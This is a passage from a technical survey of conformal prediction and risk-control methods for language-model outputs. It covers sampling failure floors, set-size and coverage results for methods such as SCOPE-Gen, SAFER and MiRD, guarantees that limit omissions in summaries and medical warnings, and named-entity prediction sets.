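Frequency also fails when the model is consistently wrong. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) gives the example of a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in nine of ten samples and Canberra in one. A frequency threshold low enough to include Canberra would also admit any answer that appears once in ten samples, on every question. The paper's method raises the uncertainty score when the dominant group of answers shows signs of being fragile, such as members that are far apart in meaning. In the Sydney example, the score rises from 0.55 to 0.62, which is enough to withhold the answer but doesn't rank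 Canberra any higher.

### Duplicates and meaning groups

Set size depends on how a method counts repeated answers. If a strong model gives the right answer in nine of ten samples, a set that keeps every sample above the threshold contains that answer nine times. The average set size of 1.03 for LLaMA-3-70B makes sense only if repeated answers count once.

In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) score each sample by its token probabilities, its average similarity to the other samples and the size of its meaning group. They apply conformal risk control to the resulting sets and remove answers that repeat a meaning. They group two answers together if a language-inference model judges that each implies the other.

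Removing duplicates after calibration can break the guarantee. Suppose the test groups "1 August 1964" with "1 August 1965" and the system keeps only the more frequent date. If that date is wrong, the set loses its only correct answer, and this kind of loss was not included in calibration. Picking one representative per group first and calibrating on the representatives fixes this. Grouping errors then count toward the calibration loss, and the threshold is adjusted to compensate where possible.

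### Filtering in stages

Checking answers is the most laborious part of calibration when an expert has to do it. The method of Quach and colleagues requires checking up to 20 sampled answers per example. SCOPE-Gen, by Kladny and colleagues, usually requires far fewer checks.

SCOPE-Gen first draws samples until a calibrated stopping rule applies. A diversity filter then repeatedly selects the sample least similar to those already selected, stopping at its own threshold. A quality filter does the same in order of quality. Each stage has one threshold and only adds answers to its set, so split conformal prediction can calibrate it. Calibrating a stage requires only the position of the first admissible answer in the order, so the expert can stop checking there.

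The probability that the final set contains an admissible answer is the probability that sampling finds one, multiplied by the probabilities that each of the two filters keeps one if it receives one. For a total risk of 0.3, Kladny and colleagues allow a risk of 0.248 for sampling and 0.035 for each filter, since 0.752 × 0.965 × 0.965 ≈ 0.70. Each stage uses its own part of the calibration data.

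They compared the two methods over 300 repetitions with 600 calibration examples and α = 0.3. The trivia answers came from Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Set size: Quach and colleagues | Set size: SCOPE-Gen | Checks per example: Quach and colleagues | Checks per example: SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 2.0 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| News summaries | 6.7 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.5 |
| Chest X-ray reports | 14.4 | 7.4 | 20 | 4.2 |

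For 600 X-rays, this is the difference between a radiologist having 12,000 reports to check and having about 2,500, although the experiment used automatic checks. On the X-ray task, coverage was slightly above the 70% target and moved closer to it as the calibration set grew from 300 to 1,200 examples.

The older method produces larger sets partly because only its guarantee protects against unlucky calibration sets. To make the guarantees comparable, Kladny and colleagues use the fact that a risk of at most a with probability 1 − δ implies an average risk of at most a + δ − aδ. With δ = 0.03, the older method has to reach a = 0.278 to match an average risk of 0.3, and it needs a further margin to be confident of reaching that level. A developer who wants protection against unlucky calibration sets would have to accept larger sets than SCOPE-Gen's.

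Filtering doesn't always make the sets smaller, because each filter uses up some of the permitted risk and some of the data. On news summaries, SCOPE-Gen's average set size was 3.3 without any filter, 3.7 with both filters, and 3.0 with only a version of the diversity filter. On trivia questions, filtering cut the average from 2.05 to 1.20, probably because short answers repeat each other word for word.

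With 600 examples, calibration on the X-ray task failed in 20% of repetitions for SCOPE-Gen and 24% for the older method, leaving no usable set.

### Rewording the question

Rewording a question can change a model's probabilities. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (October 2026), Xin, Qiang and colleagues try to make prediction sets less sensitive to wording. They reword the question but not the answers. Their main tests use multiple-choice questions with six options, so they don't need to sample answers.

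They train a small neural network to predict the right option from the language model's internal state. An option's score is one minus the probability the network assigns to it, averaged over several rewordings of the question. Ordinary coverage is guaranteed when calibration and test questions go through the same process. If only the test questions are reworded, the guarantee also needs the assumption that rewording an already reworded question gives the same range of results as rewording the original.

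With Qwen3-8B and a 90% target, the sets for MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, averaged 2.05 options with 90.9% coverage. Sets built with the standard score, one minus the model's own probability, averaged 2.18 options. The reduction was larger with the weaker Phi-3-small, from 5.65 options to 3.59, and small with Llama-3.1-8B, from 2.63 to 2.52.

Most of the gain has little to do with rewording. Xin and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time and averaged the results on reworded test questions over five collections.

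| Score (Qwen3-8B) | Coverage | Set size |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 91.4% | 2.89 |
| Small network, trained on original questions | 89.6% | 1.37 |
| Small network, trained on rewordings too | 90.0% | 1.36 |
| The same network, averaged over six wordings | 89.8% | 1.33 |

The small network, which was trained on 4,000 labelled questions from each collection, accounts for nearly all of the reduction. On one collection, about summaries with invented content, it raised accuracy from 60% to 94%. It may have learned what wrong options tend to look like in that collection, which wouldn't help elsewhere. Averaging over wordings does make the sets more stable, with 16% fewer options entering or leaving when a question is reworded.

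In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) has the model restate or clarify each open question five times, samples answers to every version, and groups all the answers by meaning. Groups enter the prediction set from largest to smallest until the set holds more than a certain share of the samples. That share is higher for questions where the answers disagree. Azizi separates disagreement between versions, a sign that the question is ambiguous, from disagreement within a version, a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. Accounting for the second kind as well as the first left the average set size about the same. Coverage averaged only 65% across 30 pairings of models and question collections, because the guarantee applies only where some group matches the reference answer.

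## When no sampled answer is acceptable

No threshold can add an acceptable answer that the model never sampled, so the miss rate cannot be lower than the share of questions with no acceptable sample.

A set can miss because no sample is admissible, or because the filter removes every sample that is. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, write the total as

total miss rate = P(no admissible sample) + P(filter removes them all, given at least one) × P(at least one).

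Suppose 80 of 1,000 questions have no admissible sample. If the filter fails on 5% of the other 920, it adds 46 misses, for a total of 126, or 12.6%. To keep the total to 10%, the filter could fail on at most 20 of the 920, about 2.2%. No confidence score could bring the total down to 5% with these samples. If 5% were requested, conformal risk control would fall back on λmax and return every sample, and the risk would still be 8%.

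### The floor for token-level F1

The best-answer F1 loss also has a floor, which is the average loss when each set contains all the samples. The total loss is this floor plus the average loss that filtering adds.

Suppose that on 70 of 100 questions the samples include an exact match, on 20 the best sample has an F1 of 2/3, and on 10 no sample shares a word with a reference. If the loss is 1 minus the best F1 in the set, the floor on the average loss is (20 × 1/3 + 10 × 1)/100 = 0.167. If the filter then removes the exact match on six questions, leaving an answer with an F1 of 2/3, and removes every overlapping answer on three of the 20 partial matches, each change adds 0.02 and the average loss rises to 0.207.

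With an exact-match loss, the floor for the same samples would be 0.30, so a risk level of 0.2 is not possible. It is possible for the F1 loss with a slightly more lenient filter. If a developer turns F1 into a yes-or-no test, the floor depends heavily on the cut-off. It is 0.10 if the test requires an F1 of at least 0.6, and 0.30 if it requires at least 0.7.

### How high the floor is

Hu and colleagues measured the floor on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, and the table gives the share with no admissible sample. The similarity tests accept an answer if a sentence-comparison model scores it above the cut-off. The entailment test requires that the answer implies the reference or the reference implies the answer, and that neither contradicts the other.

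| Model and admission test | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, similarity above 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, similarity above 0.6 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, similarity above 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, entailment | 17.8% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, entailment | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

The admission test affects the floor more than the number of samples does. Going from 5 samples to 20 lowers the floor by 35 to 60%, while relaxing the similarity cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5 lowers it from 13.5% to 1.1%. A very low floor may simply mean that the test accepts wrong answers. Under the entailment test, the larger model does better with 5 samples than the smaller one does with 20.

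Extra samples help less and less because models repeat their mistakes. Azizi drew 50 answers per question and aimed for 90% coverage. Each row below shows results for Qwen3-8B on 60 to 150 test questions.

| Question collection | Questions with a matching sample | Coverage | Distinct answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 66.7% | 66.7% | 1.30 |
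| PopQA (factual questions) | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |
| AmbigInst (ambiguous instructions) | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |

Where fewer than 90% of questions had a matching sample, coverage equalled the percentage that did. The sets were still small, so a small set doesn't show that the model can answer correctly. On SimpleQA, the sets averaged fewer than two answers, even though they should contain nearly every distinct answer among the 50 samples. The model kept giving the same one or two answers, and on 63% of the questions none was right.

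A larger model helped only a little. Across all six collections, 61.1% of questions had a matching sample with Qwen3-8B and 66.0% with Qwen3-32B.

### Calibrating only on answerable questions

Some older methods, including ConU from the previous section, drop calibration questions that have no admissible sample or assume there are none. Their guarantee therefore covers only new questions with an admissible sample, and nobody can identify those questions without knowing the answers.

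In the example with 1,000 questions, 95% coverage of the answerable ones means 87.4% coverage overall. If half the questions had no admissible sample, the same guarantee would allow overall coverage of 47.5%.

TRON, another of these methods, also calibrates how many samples to draw. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) tested it without removing unanswerable questions. With the model OpenChat-3.5 and a permitted failure rate of 3%, TRON's sample size left more than 6% of TriviaQA test questions without an admissible answer.

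A calibration set with no failures doesn't prove that every new question is answerable. After 1,000 questions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

### Bounding the failure rate

An early approach, in *Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez, 2023), was to measure the failure rate of beam search and include it in the guarantee. Beam search extends several partial sequences at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step. The paper calibrates the filter on examples whose correct sequence is in the final beam. It then uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which derives confidence limits directly from the binomial distribution, to compute a lower bound on the chance that a new example's correct sequence is in the beam. The guaranteed coverage is (1 − α) times this bound.

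The experiments used small models trained to add whole numbers and to predict the products of chemical reactions, with 15,000 calibration examples per task. For reactions, a beam of ten contained the correct product 69.9% of the time. With α = 0.05 for the filter, the guaranteed coverage was 65.8% and the measured coverage was 66.3%. Lowering α to 0.01 raised these only to 68.3% and 69.2%, respectively. For addition, a beam of five contained the correct answer 96.1% of the time, and the guaranteed coverage at α = 0.05 was 91.1%.

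The other method lets the beam grow by keeping every partial sequence that passes a threshold calibrated separately for each step. If each step drops the correct sequence with probability at most α, coverage after L steps is at least (1 − α)^L. This bound falls as L grows, and the reaction products had up to 50 tokens.

| α per step | Guaranteed coverage | Measured coverage | Average sequences returned |
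|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 69.3% | 4.1 |
| 0.005 | 77.8% | 80.6% | 47 |

Exceeding the fixed beam's limit thus took about 47 sequences per example, and many beams held more than 100. The method also needs the model's token probabilities and a single correct sequence, so it suits chemistry better than open questions with many acceptable wordings.

SAFER instead lets the developer choose the highest acceptable failure rate α, then finds how many samples to draw. For each possible number of samples, it counts the calibration questions with no admissible sample and computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true failure rate. It picks the smallest number whose bound is at most α. With 1,000 calibration questions, α = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the bound permits at most 38 failures, whereas the conformal risk control formula would permit 49. The search needs no correction for multiple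 testing, because extra samples can't turn a success into a failure.

If even the maximum number of samples isn't enough, SAFER declines the risk level. It does so for all questions at once, since it can't identify the unanswerable ones. Otherwise it calibrates a filter by conformal risk control on the answerable questions, with a second risk level β. The limit on the total miss rate is

1 − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − αβ.

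Wang and colleagues tested SAFER on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, accepting answers with a similarity of at least 0.6. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the limit on the miss rate is 14.5%, and the average miss rates on TriviaQA were 12.5 to 13.8%. At β = 0.1, filtering cut the average set for Llama-3.1-8B from 7.9 answers to 5.5. On CoQA, which asks questions about a given passage, they used α = 0.25, which raised the limit to 32.5%, and the miss rates were 27 to 31%.

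The paper states that the combined limit holds for at least 95% of calibration sets, but its proof establishes this only for the sampling step, because conformal risk control limits the filter's error only on average. With α = β = 0.05, OpenChat-3.5 had a miss rate of 8.9% ± 1.3 percentage points, against a limit of 9.75%. If the 1.3 points are a standard deviation across random splits, well over 5% of splits probably exceeded the limit, although noise in the test data accounts for some of that. The fixed-beam guarantee also holds only on average, but this matters much less with 15,000 calibration examples.

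### Keeping unanswerable questions in the calibration set

A simpler option, which Su and colleagues also use, is to count unanswerable calibration questions as misses at every threshold. The standard rule then controls the total miss rate with a single α. Li and colleagues do this and also compute the lowest α that the samples allow. If 80 of 1,000 calibration questions are unanswerable, α must be at least 81/1001, or about 0.081, under the standard rule. Their formula gives 80/1001 because it leaves out the fictitious example with the worst loss, but the difference is negligible at this sample size.

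The experiments tested five models on 4,000 questions from each of six datasets, including medical and financial ones, with 20 sampled answers per question. Coverage generally missed its target when α was below the computed minimum and met it when α was above. Calibrating on 10% of the TriviaQA questions instead of 50% made little difference to coverage or set size.

The guarantee is less secure when α is close to the computed minimum, because that minimum depends on which calibration questions the developer drew. Suppose 10% of all questions have no acceptable sampled answer and the developer wants α = 0.095. No threshold can achieve this, but about one in five calibration sets of 2,000 questions would contain few enough of these failures to put the computed minimum at or below 0.095. A developer should therefore choose an α comfortably above the computed minimum.

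MiRD also keeps every calibration question, but it bounds the two sources of error separately. Its estimate of the failure rate is (failures + 1)/(n + 1), which on average is at least the true rate. The limit on the total error is α + (1 − α) × this estimate. Hu and colleagues show that their estimate is lower than a Clopper–Pearson bound, but only the Clopper–Pearson bound protects against unlucky calibration sets.

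MiRD's filter gives each unanswerable calibration question the worst possible score. The main proof assumes that the scores of reference answers in calibration behave like those of the best admissible samples on new questions, which ordinary exchangeability doesn't imply. Hu and colleagues also give a simpler argument without this assumption. Adding worst scores can only raise the threshold, so the sets are at least as large as those from calibrating on answerable questions alone.

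Those worst scores also make the limit looser than necessary. With 80 failures in 1,000 and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 951st score, which belongs to one of the failures. MiRD then returns every sample and misses about 8% of questions, although its stated limit is 12.7%. At α = 0.12, the threshold is an answerable question's score. The usual counting argument then gives a limit of about 12% on the total miss rate, while MiRD's formula gives 19%. With this score, MiRD's threshold is in effect the one Li and colleagues' rule would choose.

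The next table shows each guarantee applied to the same data, in which 80 of 1,000 calibration questions are failures. The permitted filter error is 5%, and the confidence level is 95% for methods that use one.

| Method | Stated limit on the miss rate | Questions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating on answerable questions only | 5% | Those with an admissible sample |
| Fixed beam (Deutschmann and colleagues) | 14.1% | All |
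| SAFER, with α = 0.096 | 14.1% | All |
| MiRD | 12.7% | All |
| Single α (Li and colleagues) | Any chosen level from 8.1% up | All |

The lowest limit in the table has the weakest guarantee. The fixed beam and SAFER have the same limit because both multiply the two success rates. Their limit is higher than MiRD's because they allow for the possibility that the failure rate was underestimated by chance.

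### Adding an "everything else" label

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) makes any α achievable by adding a label that stands for every answer the model didn't produce. A set with this label counts as containing the right answer, so the guarantee covers all questions. But the user learns from the label only that the answer may be missing, so the aim is to use it as rarely as possible.

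The method uses the Good–Turing estimator to decide which questions need the label. The estimated probability that the next sample will be a new answer is the share of samples whose answer has appeared exactly once. If ten samples contain five different answers, which appear 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times, the estimate is 3/10. One answer appeared exactly twice, so another sample would lower the estimate by about 2 × 1/10² = 0.02. The method keeps sampling while this reduction is above a cut-off tuned to an average budget.

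The label enters a set only after all the sampled answers have. In the running example with α = 0.05, returning every sample covers 92% of questions, so the label must cover at least another 3%. If the estimator identified unanswerable questions perfectly, only 3% of sets would need the label.

The experiments used 250 to 300 questions per task, with answers from Llama-3-8B or Mixtral-8x7B. Noorani and colleagues added the label to the two older methods as well and gave all three the same average number of samples.

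| Task | Target coverage | Sets with the label: Quach and colleagues | Sets with the label: SCOPE-Gen | Sets with the label: query-oracle method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming shapes from drawing code | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Working out dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

On the arithmetic problems, coverage was 95% and 16% of sets had the label, so at least 79% of questions got a set that contained the right answer and no label. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which weren't designed to use such a label. The share of sets with the label also varied by about 14 percentage points between splits.

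The quality of the estimator affects the number of labels but not the coverage guarantee. Good–Turing estimates how likely the model is to give a new answer, which may have little to do with whether the right answer is missing. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in all ten samples, no answer has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though Canberra is missing. This problem doesn't arise for the ideal model that Noorani and colleagues use to derive their rules, because its answers follow the true distribution.

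Azizi's experiments suggest this is a serious problem in practice. Across 29 combinations of models and question collections, with 50 samples per question, the estimator ranked a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The calibration part of the query-oracle method put the label on 85% of questions. A detector trained to recognise sampling failures ranked such pairs correctly 78% of the time and put the label on 46% of questions. Its coverage, counting the label as correct when no sample matched, was 92.4% against a target of 90%. About 43% of the questions it labelled did have a matching answer among the samples.

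Azizi also tried to predict sampling failures from the question alone. A classifier selects the questions it predicts the model can answer, and calibration uses only those. If a share ρ of the selected questions have no matching sample, coverage on the selected questions lies between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, coverage is between 70% and 80%, so the 90% target is still impossible.

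Measured coverage averaged 74% on the selected questions and 65% on all questions. The classifier was weak, ranking a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one only 67% of the time. The guarantee covers only the selected questions. Dropping unanswerable questions from calibration also limits the guarantee to a subset, but here the system can identify which new questions are in the subset before it answers them.

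## Experiments that limit omissions in extraction and summaries

A system that picks out important sentences from a document has all the candidates from the start. It can always return the whole document, which omits nothing, so the floor on omissions that limits sampled answers does not apply. The remaining question is how much text the system can remove before it omits too many important sentences.

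### Summaries made of source sentences

Kuwahara and colleagues tested their method, Conformal Importance Summarization, on five public collections. It is the rule described earlier, which keeps every sentence whose importance score reaches a calibrated cut-off, so that recall is at least β with probability at least 1 − α.

Each calibration document has its own highest safe cut-off, for which Huang and colleagues give a short formula. If a document has m important sentences, its cut-off is the score of the r-th lowest of them, where

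r = m − ⌈βm⌉ + 1.

With β = 0.8 and ten important sentences, r is 3, so the summary may omit the two lowest-scoring ones. With three important sentences, r is 1, so the summary must keep all three.

The table shows the results for β = 0.8, α = 0.2 and 100 calibration documents, with scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column is the average length multiplied by the share of sentences kept, so it is approximate.

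| Collection | Sentences per document | Share that is important | Share removed | Sentences left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company earnings calls (ECTSum) | 45.6 | 10% | 37% | 29 |
| Customer-service chats in Chinese (CSDS) | 25.5 | 27% | 49% | 13 |
| News articles (CNN/Daily Mail) | 31.0 | 10% | 26% | 23 |
| Scientific papers, main sections only (SciTLDR) | 40.7 | 6% | 41% | 24 |
| Scientific papers, full text (SciTLDR) | 216 | 1.4% | 47% | 114 |
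| Doctor–patient conversations (MTS-Dialog) | 6.4 | 81% | 14% | 5.5 |

Kuwahara and colleagues report the share of important sentences in full papers as 0.0014 in one table and 0.014 in another. The second figure must be right, because 0.14% of 216 sentences is less than one sentence per paper.

The last two rows show that the share of sentences removed is a poor measure of success on its own. In the conversations, each "sentence" is a doctor's question merged with the patient's replies, and about five of the six in a conversation are important. A perfect scorer that kept every important one could remove only 19%, so removing 14% is respectable. In the full papers, about three of the 216 sentences are important, and a perfect scorer could remove more than 98%. Removing 47% leaves the reader to search about 114 sentences for those three.

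Part of the contrast comes from the labels. GPT-4o mini labelled the conversations and tended to mark more sentences as important. For the papers, a program picked the source sentences most similar to short summaries written by authors and reviewers. Only the earnings calls and the customer chats came with labels for individual sentences.

The papers are also hard because, with three important sentences, a recall of 0.8 means finding all three. The cut-off then depends on the lowest-scoring one. A simple method that scores a sentence by its similarity to the rest of the paper removed 50% of the text, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Gemini had much higher average precision (0.24 against 0.14). This can happen because average precision depends mostly on the top of the ranking, while the cut-off depends on the important sentences near the bottom.

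On the earnings calls, the share of summaries that reached the recall target β averaged 80%, which matched the intended share. The standard deviation between random splits was 4 percentage points. With 25 calibration documents instead of 100, it doubled to 8 points, and the share of text removed fell from 33% to 28%. Average recall was usually above β, because β is the minimum recall intended for most documents, not the intended average.

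Kuwahara and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini label each sentence as important or not, without calibration. Its summaries were shorter than calibrated ones at the same recall, but a developer can't choose that recall in advance and would need labelled documents to measure it.

Better scores could shorten the summaries. The averaged scores of Huang and colleagues, described earlier, need 150 to 440 labels per task, including the examples in the scoring prompts, which must be separate from the calibration documents. Averaging the scores before calibration preserves the 1 − α guarantee, whereas a majority vote between separately calibrated sets guarantees only 1 − 2α.

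### When a model rewrites the extract

A summary made of copied sentences often reads badly, so Kuwahara and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to shorten it while keeping all the information. The theorem covers the copied sentences but not the rewritten text, because the model may drop an important point or add a false one.

On the earnings calls, rewriting lowered coverage but still worked far better than asking the model to summarise the original transcript and retain a stated share of the important information. Direct summarisation met the recall target for only 55–70% of summaries, when the goal was 80%. The two kinds of summary were about the same length, so separating the choice of content from the writing improved recall without adding length. GPT-4o mini both did the rewriting and judged whether each important sentence was preserved, so these figures depend on its judgment of its own work.

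A developer could get a guarantee for the rewritten text by measuring recall after the rewriting step and calibrating on that. Recall might then not rise steadily as the cut-off falls, because a model given more sentences may drop more of them. Learn then Test would still work in that case. The guarantee would hold for recall as the judge measures it.

### Warnings about medical summaries

CARE, the system of Bedi and colleagues, lists likely omissions and flags hallucinations, which are summary sentences that the source doesn't support. It doesn't change the summary.

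Llama-3.3-70B wrote the summaries, and GPT-5 labelled the errors in them. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, rated each sentence five times on three-level scales for support, importance and presence in the summary. The thresholds apply to the scores, which are averages of these ratings.

The loss for the hallucination control is 1 if any unsupported sentence in the document goes unflagged, and conformal risk control sets its single threshold. The loss for the omission control is the share of a document's omissions that the list misses, and Learn then Test certifies its pair of cut-offs. The permitted risk was 15% for both, and results are averages over 100 random splits.

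| Collection | Summary sentences flagged | Documents with an unflagged hallucination | Source sentences shown | Average share of omissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 13.7% | 12.2% | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Hospital-stay notes | 13.5% | 12.5% | 62.0% | 10.4% |
| Radiology reports | 24.4% | 5.7% | 26.4% | 2.0% |
| Discharge records | 22.6% | 12.8% | 65.7% | 9.1% |
| Biomedical articles | 7.7% | 6.8% | 72.2% | 7.4% |

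The hallucination control flags only one or two sentences in most summaries and catches 83–95% of the unsupported ones. On radiology reports, its risk was far below 15%, probably because five three-level ratings give only 11 possible scores, so the loss falls in large steps.

The omission control lists many sentences on long documents, and poor scoring is only part of the reason. GPT-5 labelled 49% of the source sentences in the hospital-stay notes as omissions, so roughly 50 of the 71 sentences listed per document were real omissions by that standard. The standard seems to count too many sentences as omissions, since a summary about a seventh as long as its source has to leave most of it out. Despite the long lists, 56–94% of the long documents had at least one omission that was not listed. The guarantee allows this because it bounds only the average share of omissions missed.

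Finding omissions requires two scores, one for whether a source sentence is important and one for whether the summary covers it. Importance alone doesn't distinguish what the summary covers from what it leaves out, and coverage alone isn't enough because most of what a summary leaves out is unimportant. Calibrating on importance alone is valid, but it showed 57% of the source sentences in the conversations, compared with 29% for both scores together.

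Calibrating the importance cut-off first and then hiding the sentences that the summary seems to cover can push the share of missed omissions above the limit. Suppose a document has four omissions and the importance cut-off catches them all. If the second filter wrongly treats one as covered, the loss rises from 0 to 0.25, and the calibration did not include this error. In the experiments, this method missed 19–50% of omissions on average, above the 15% limit in all five collections.

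Conformal risk control also cannot choose the pair of cut-offs directly, because there is no single order in which to search for the smallest safe setting. Relaxing either cut-off can only add sentences, but if one pair is strict on importance and lenient on absence and another is the opposite, neither pair's list contains the other's.

A simpler way to restore that order is to multiply the two scores and calibrate one threshold on the product. Bedi and colleagues tested this with the same high-probability guarantee. On radiology reports, the single threshold showed 19% of source sentences, compared with 26% for the pair of thresholds. On the other four collections, the two methods were within about four percentage points of each other. Searching over two thresholds therefore adds little, although using both scores matters a great deal.

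All these risks were measured against GPT-5's labels. On a small sample labelled by two clinicians, the hallucination control flagged 73 of the 83 sentences they considered unsupported. For omissions in the conversations, the average share missed was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, but this test covered only 15 documents. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may also make the same mistakes. When Bedi and colleagues added labelling errors that matched the judge's mistakes, the hallucination risk on discharge records rose to 27%.

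Both controls limit what a list of warnings leaves out, though one concerns missing content and the other false content. Neither limits false alarms, so a system that flagged every sentence would satisfy both.

### Named entities

Finding the people, places and organisations in a sentence is a smaller extraction task, for which a prediction set can take two forms. Singer, Sengupta and Pazdernik (2026) compare them in *Uncertainty Quantification for Named Entity Recognition via Full-Sequence and Subsequence Conformal Prediction*, using taggers, which are relatively small models that label each word, for example as "start of a person's name" or "not a name".

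A full-sequence set contains complete labellings of the sentence. For "Sarah is from New York City", one labelling might mark both names and another only the city. The set counts as correct only if one of its labellings is right for every word. The tagger generates its 100 most probable labellings. If these don't reach the threshold, the method returns all possible labellings.

A per-entity set contains the possible types of one phrase, such as "place" and "organisation" for "New York City". Singer and colleagues limit omissions for each type by calibrating a separate threshold, using only true examples of that type. At a target of 95%, at least 95% of true person names should have "person" in their set, on average.

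On Wikipedia sentences in nine languages, the full-sequence sets averaged 1.84 labellings with 96.8% coverage, and the per-entity sets averaged 1.18 types with 98.9% coverage. Coverage exceeded 95% partly because the construction sometimes adds the first candidate beyond the threshold. At a 90% target, full-sequence sets that stopped at the threshold had 89.8% coverage, and always adding one more labelling raised this to 95.3%.

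With one threshold for all languages, coverage was good on average but differed widely between languages, at 92.3% in Russian and 99.2% in Spanish. Using a separate threshold for each language brought both to about 96%, but the average Russian set grew from 1.9 labellings to 6.7, while the average Spanish set shrank from 1.8 to 1.2.

Sentences with more names are also harder, since one wrong name makes the whole labelling wrong. Singer and colleagues therefore built a third kind of set, which keeps a full labelling only if every entity in it passes its own test. If a sentence has five names and each test succeeds independently 95% of the time, all five succeed only 77% of the time. To compensate, the method raises the target for each name to 0.95^(1/5), or about 99%.

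| Names in the sentence | Full-sequence: coverage | Full-sequence: labellings | Combined: coverage | Combined: labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 1.5 | 97.7% | 7.7 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 1.6 | 96.2% | 16.4 |
| 3 | 91.0% | 1.8 | 96.4% | 24.0 |
| 4 | 90.2% | 1.9 | 96.3% | 26.2 |
| 5 | 90.7% | 2.1 | 95.7% | 28.6 |

The combined sets reach the target for every number of names, but 29 labellings of a sentence are too many to read comfortably. A penalty on low-ranked labellings cut the average combined set from 13.2 labellings (before the correction for several names) to 2.7, with 95.0% coverage overall. The correction also relies on the tagger's count of the names, which may be too low. It further assumes that the tests don't tend to fail on different sentences.

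Per-entity sets are more practical, but a limit on omissions doesn't control how many phrases are wrongly included as names. On English Wikipedia text, the calibrated set for a phrase wrongly marked as a name contained 0.12 types on average with the best of four taggers and 0.92 with the worst. Most false names therefore got an empty set with the best tagger and could be dropped, but many stayed in with the worst.

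### Limiting wrong items instead

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, limit false claims rather than omissions. They split a model's answer into claims, score how certain each one is, and delete the least certain until all the remaining claims are correct with probability at least 1 − α.

Whereas keeping every important sentence in a summary requires a cut-off no higher than the score of the document's lowest-scoring important sentence, removing every wrong claim from an answer requires a cut-off above the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim. Mohri and Hashimoto find this cut-off for each of n calibration answers, sort the values from low to high and use the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The safe extreme is an empty answer, which contains no false claims, while for summaries it is the whole document.

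Filtering raised the share of GPT-4 answers without a wrong claim from 30% to 80% for short biographies, from 78% to 93% for questions from Natural Questions, and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems. The filtered answers kept most of their claims. A claim counts as correct if the reference material implies it, so the guarantee depends on the quality of that material and on how accurately someone checks the claims against it.

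An answer of any length counts as a failure if it contains one wrong claim. Kuwahara and colleagues consider this rule too rigid, so their own guarantee has an adjustable β.

A biography can still make sense after a claim is deleted, but *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that deleting claims one at a time fails for reasoning, where each statement needs support from earlier ones. If the filter deletes step 3 of a proof, step 4 may still be true, but it no longer follows. To preserve these links, a filter needs information about which steps depend on which, and that information may not exist. Omitting a correct step from a proof can therefore be worse than keeping a wrong one. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a "no-miss" option that keeps a few wrong steps to avoid removing correct ones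 that later steps need.

### A false discovery limit without a correction

Shrestha and Kim also limit wrong items by capping the false discovery rate (FDR) of extracted medical terms. They accept every extraction whose confidence is above a cut-off, and choose the lowest cut-off that keeps the share of wrong items among accepted calibration extractions at or below α. They state that the expected share of wrong items among new accepted extractions is then at most α.

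The rule doesn't support that guarantee. It has neither the extra worst-case example of conformal risk control nor the safety margin of risk-controlling prediction sets, which Shrestha and Kim cite as their basis. The FDR is also not monotone in the cut-off, so searching for the lowest passing cut-off favours cut-offs that passed by luck.

The reported error rates exceed the limit α. On radiology reports with α = 0.10, 12.4% of the accepted extractions from GPT-4.1 and 13.0% of those from Llama-4-Maverick were wrong. In the drug-interaction sections of drug labels, with α = 0.05, 5.2% were wrong. These results don't prove the rule invalid, because a valid rule can also exceed its target on a single split, but nothing in this rule's construction would keep such excesses small on average.

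Shrestha and Kim divided individual extractions at random between calibration and testing, so extractions from the same report can appear in both. A hospital needs the limit to hold for new reports, which this split doesn't test.

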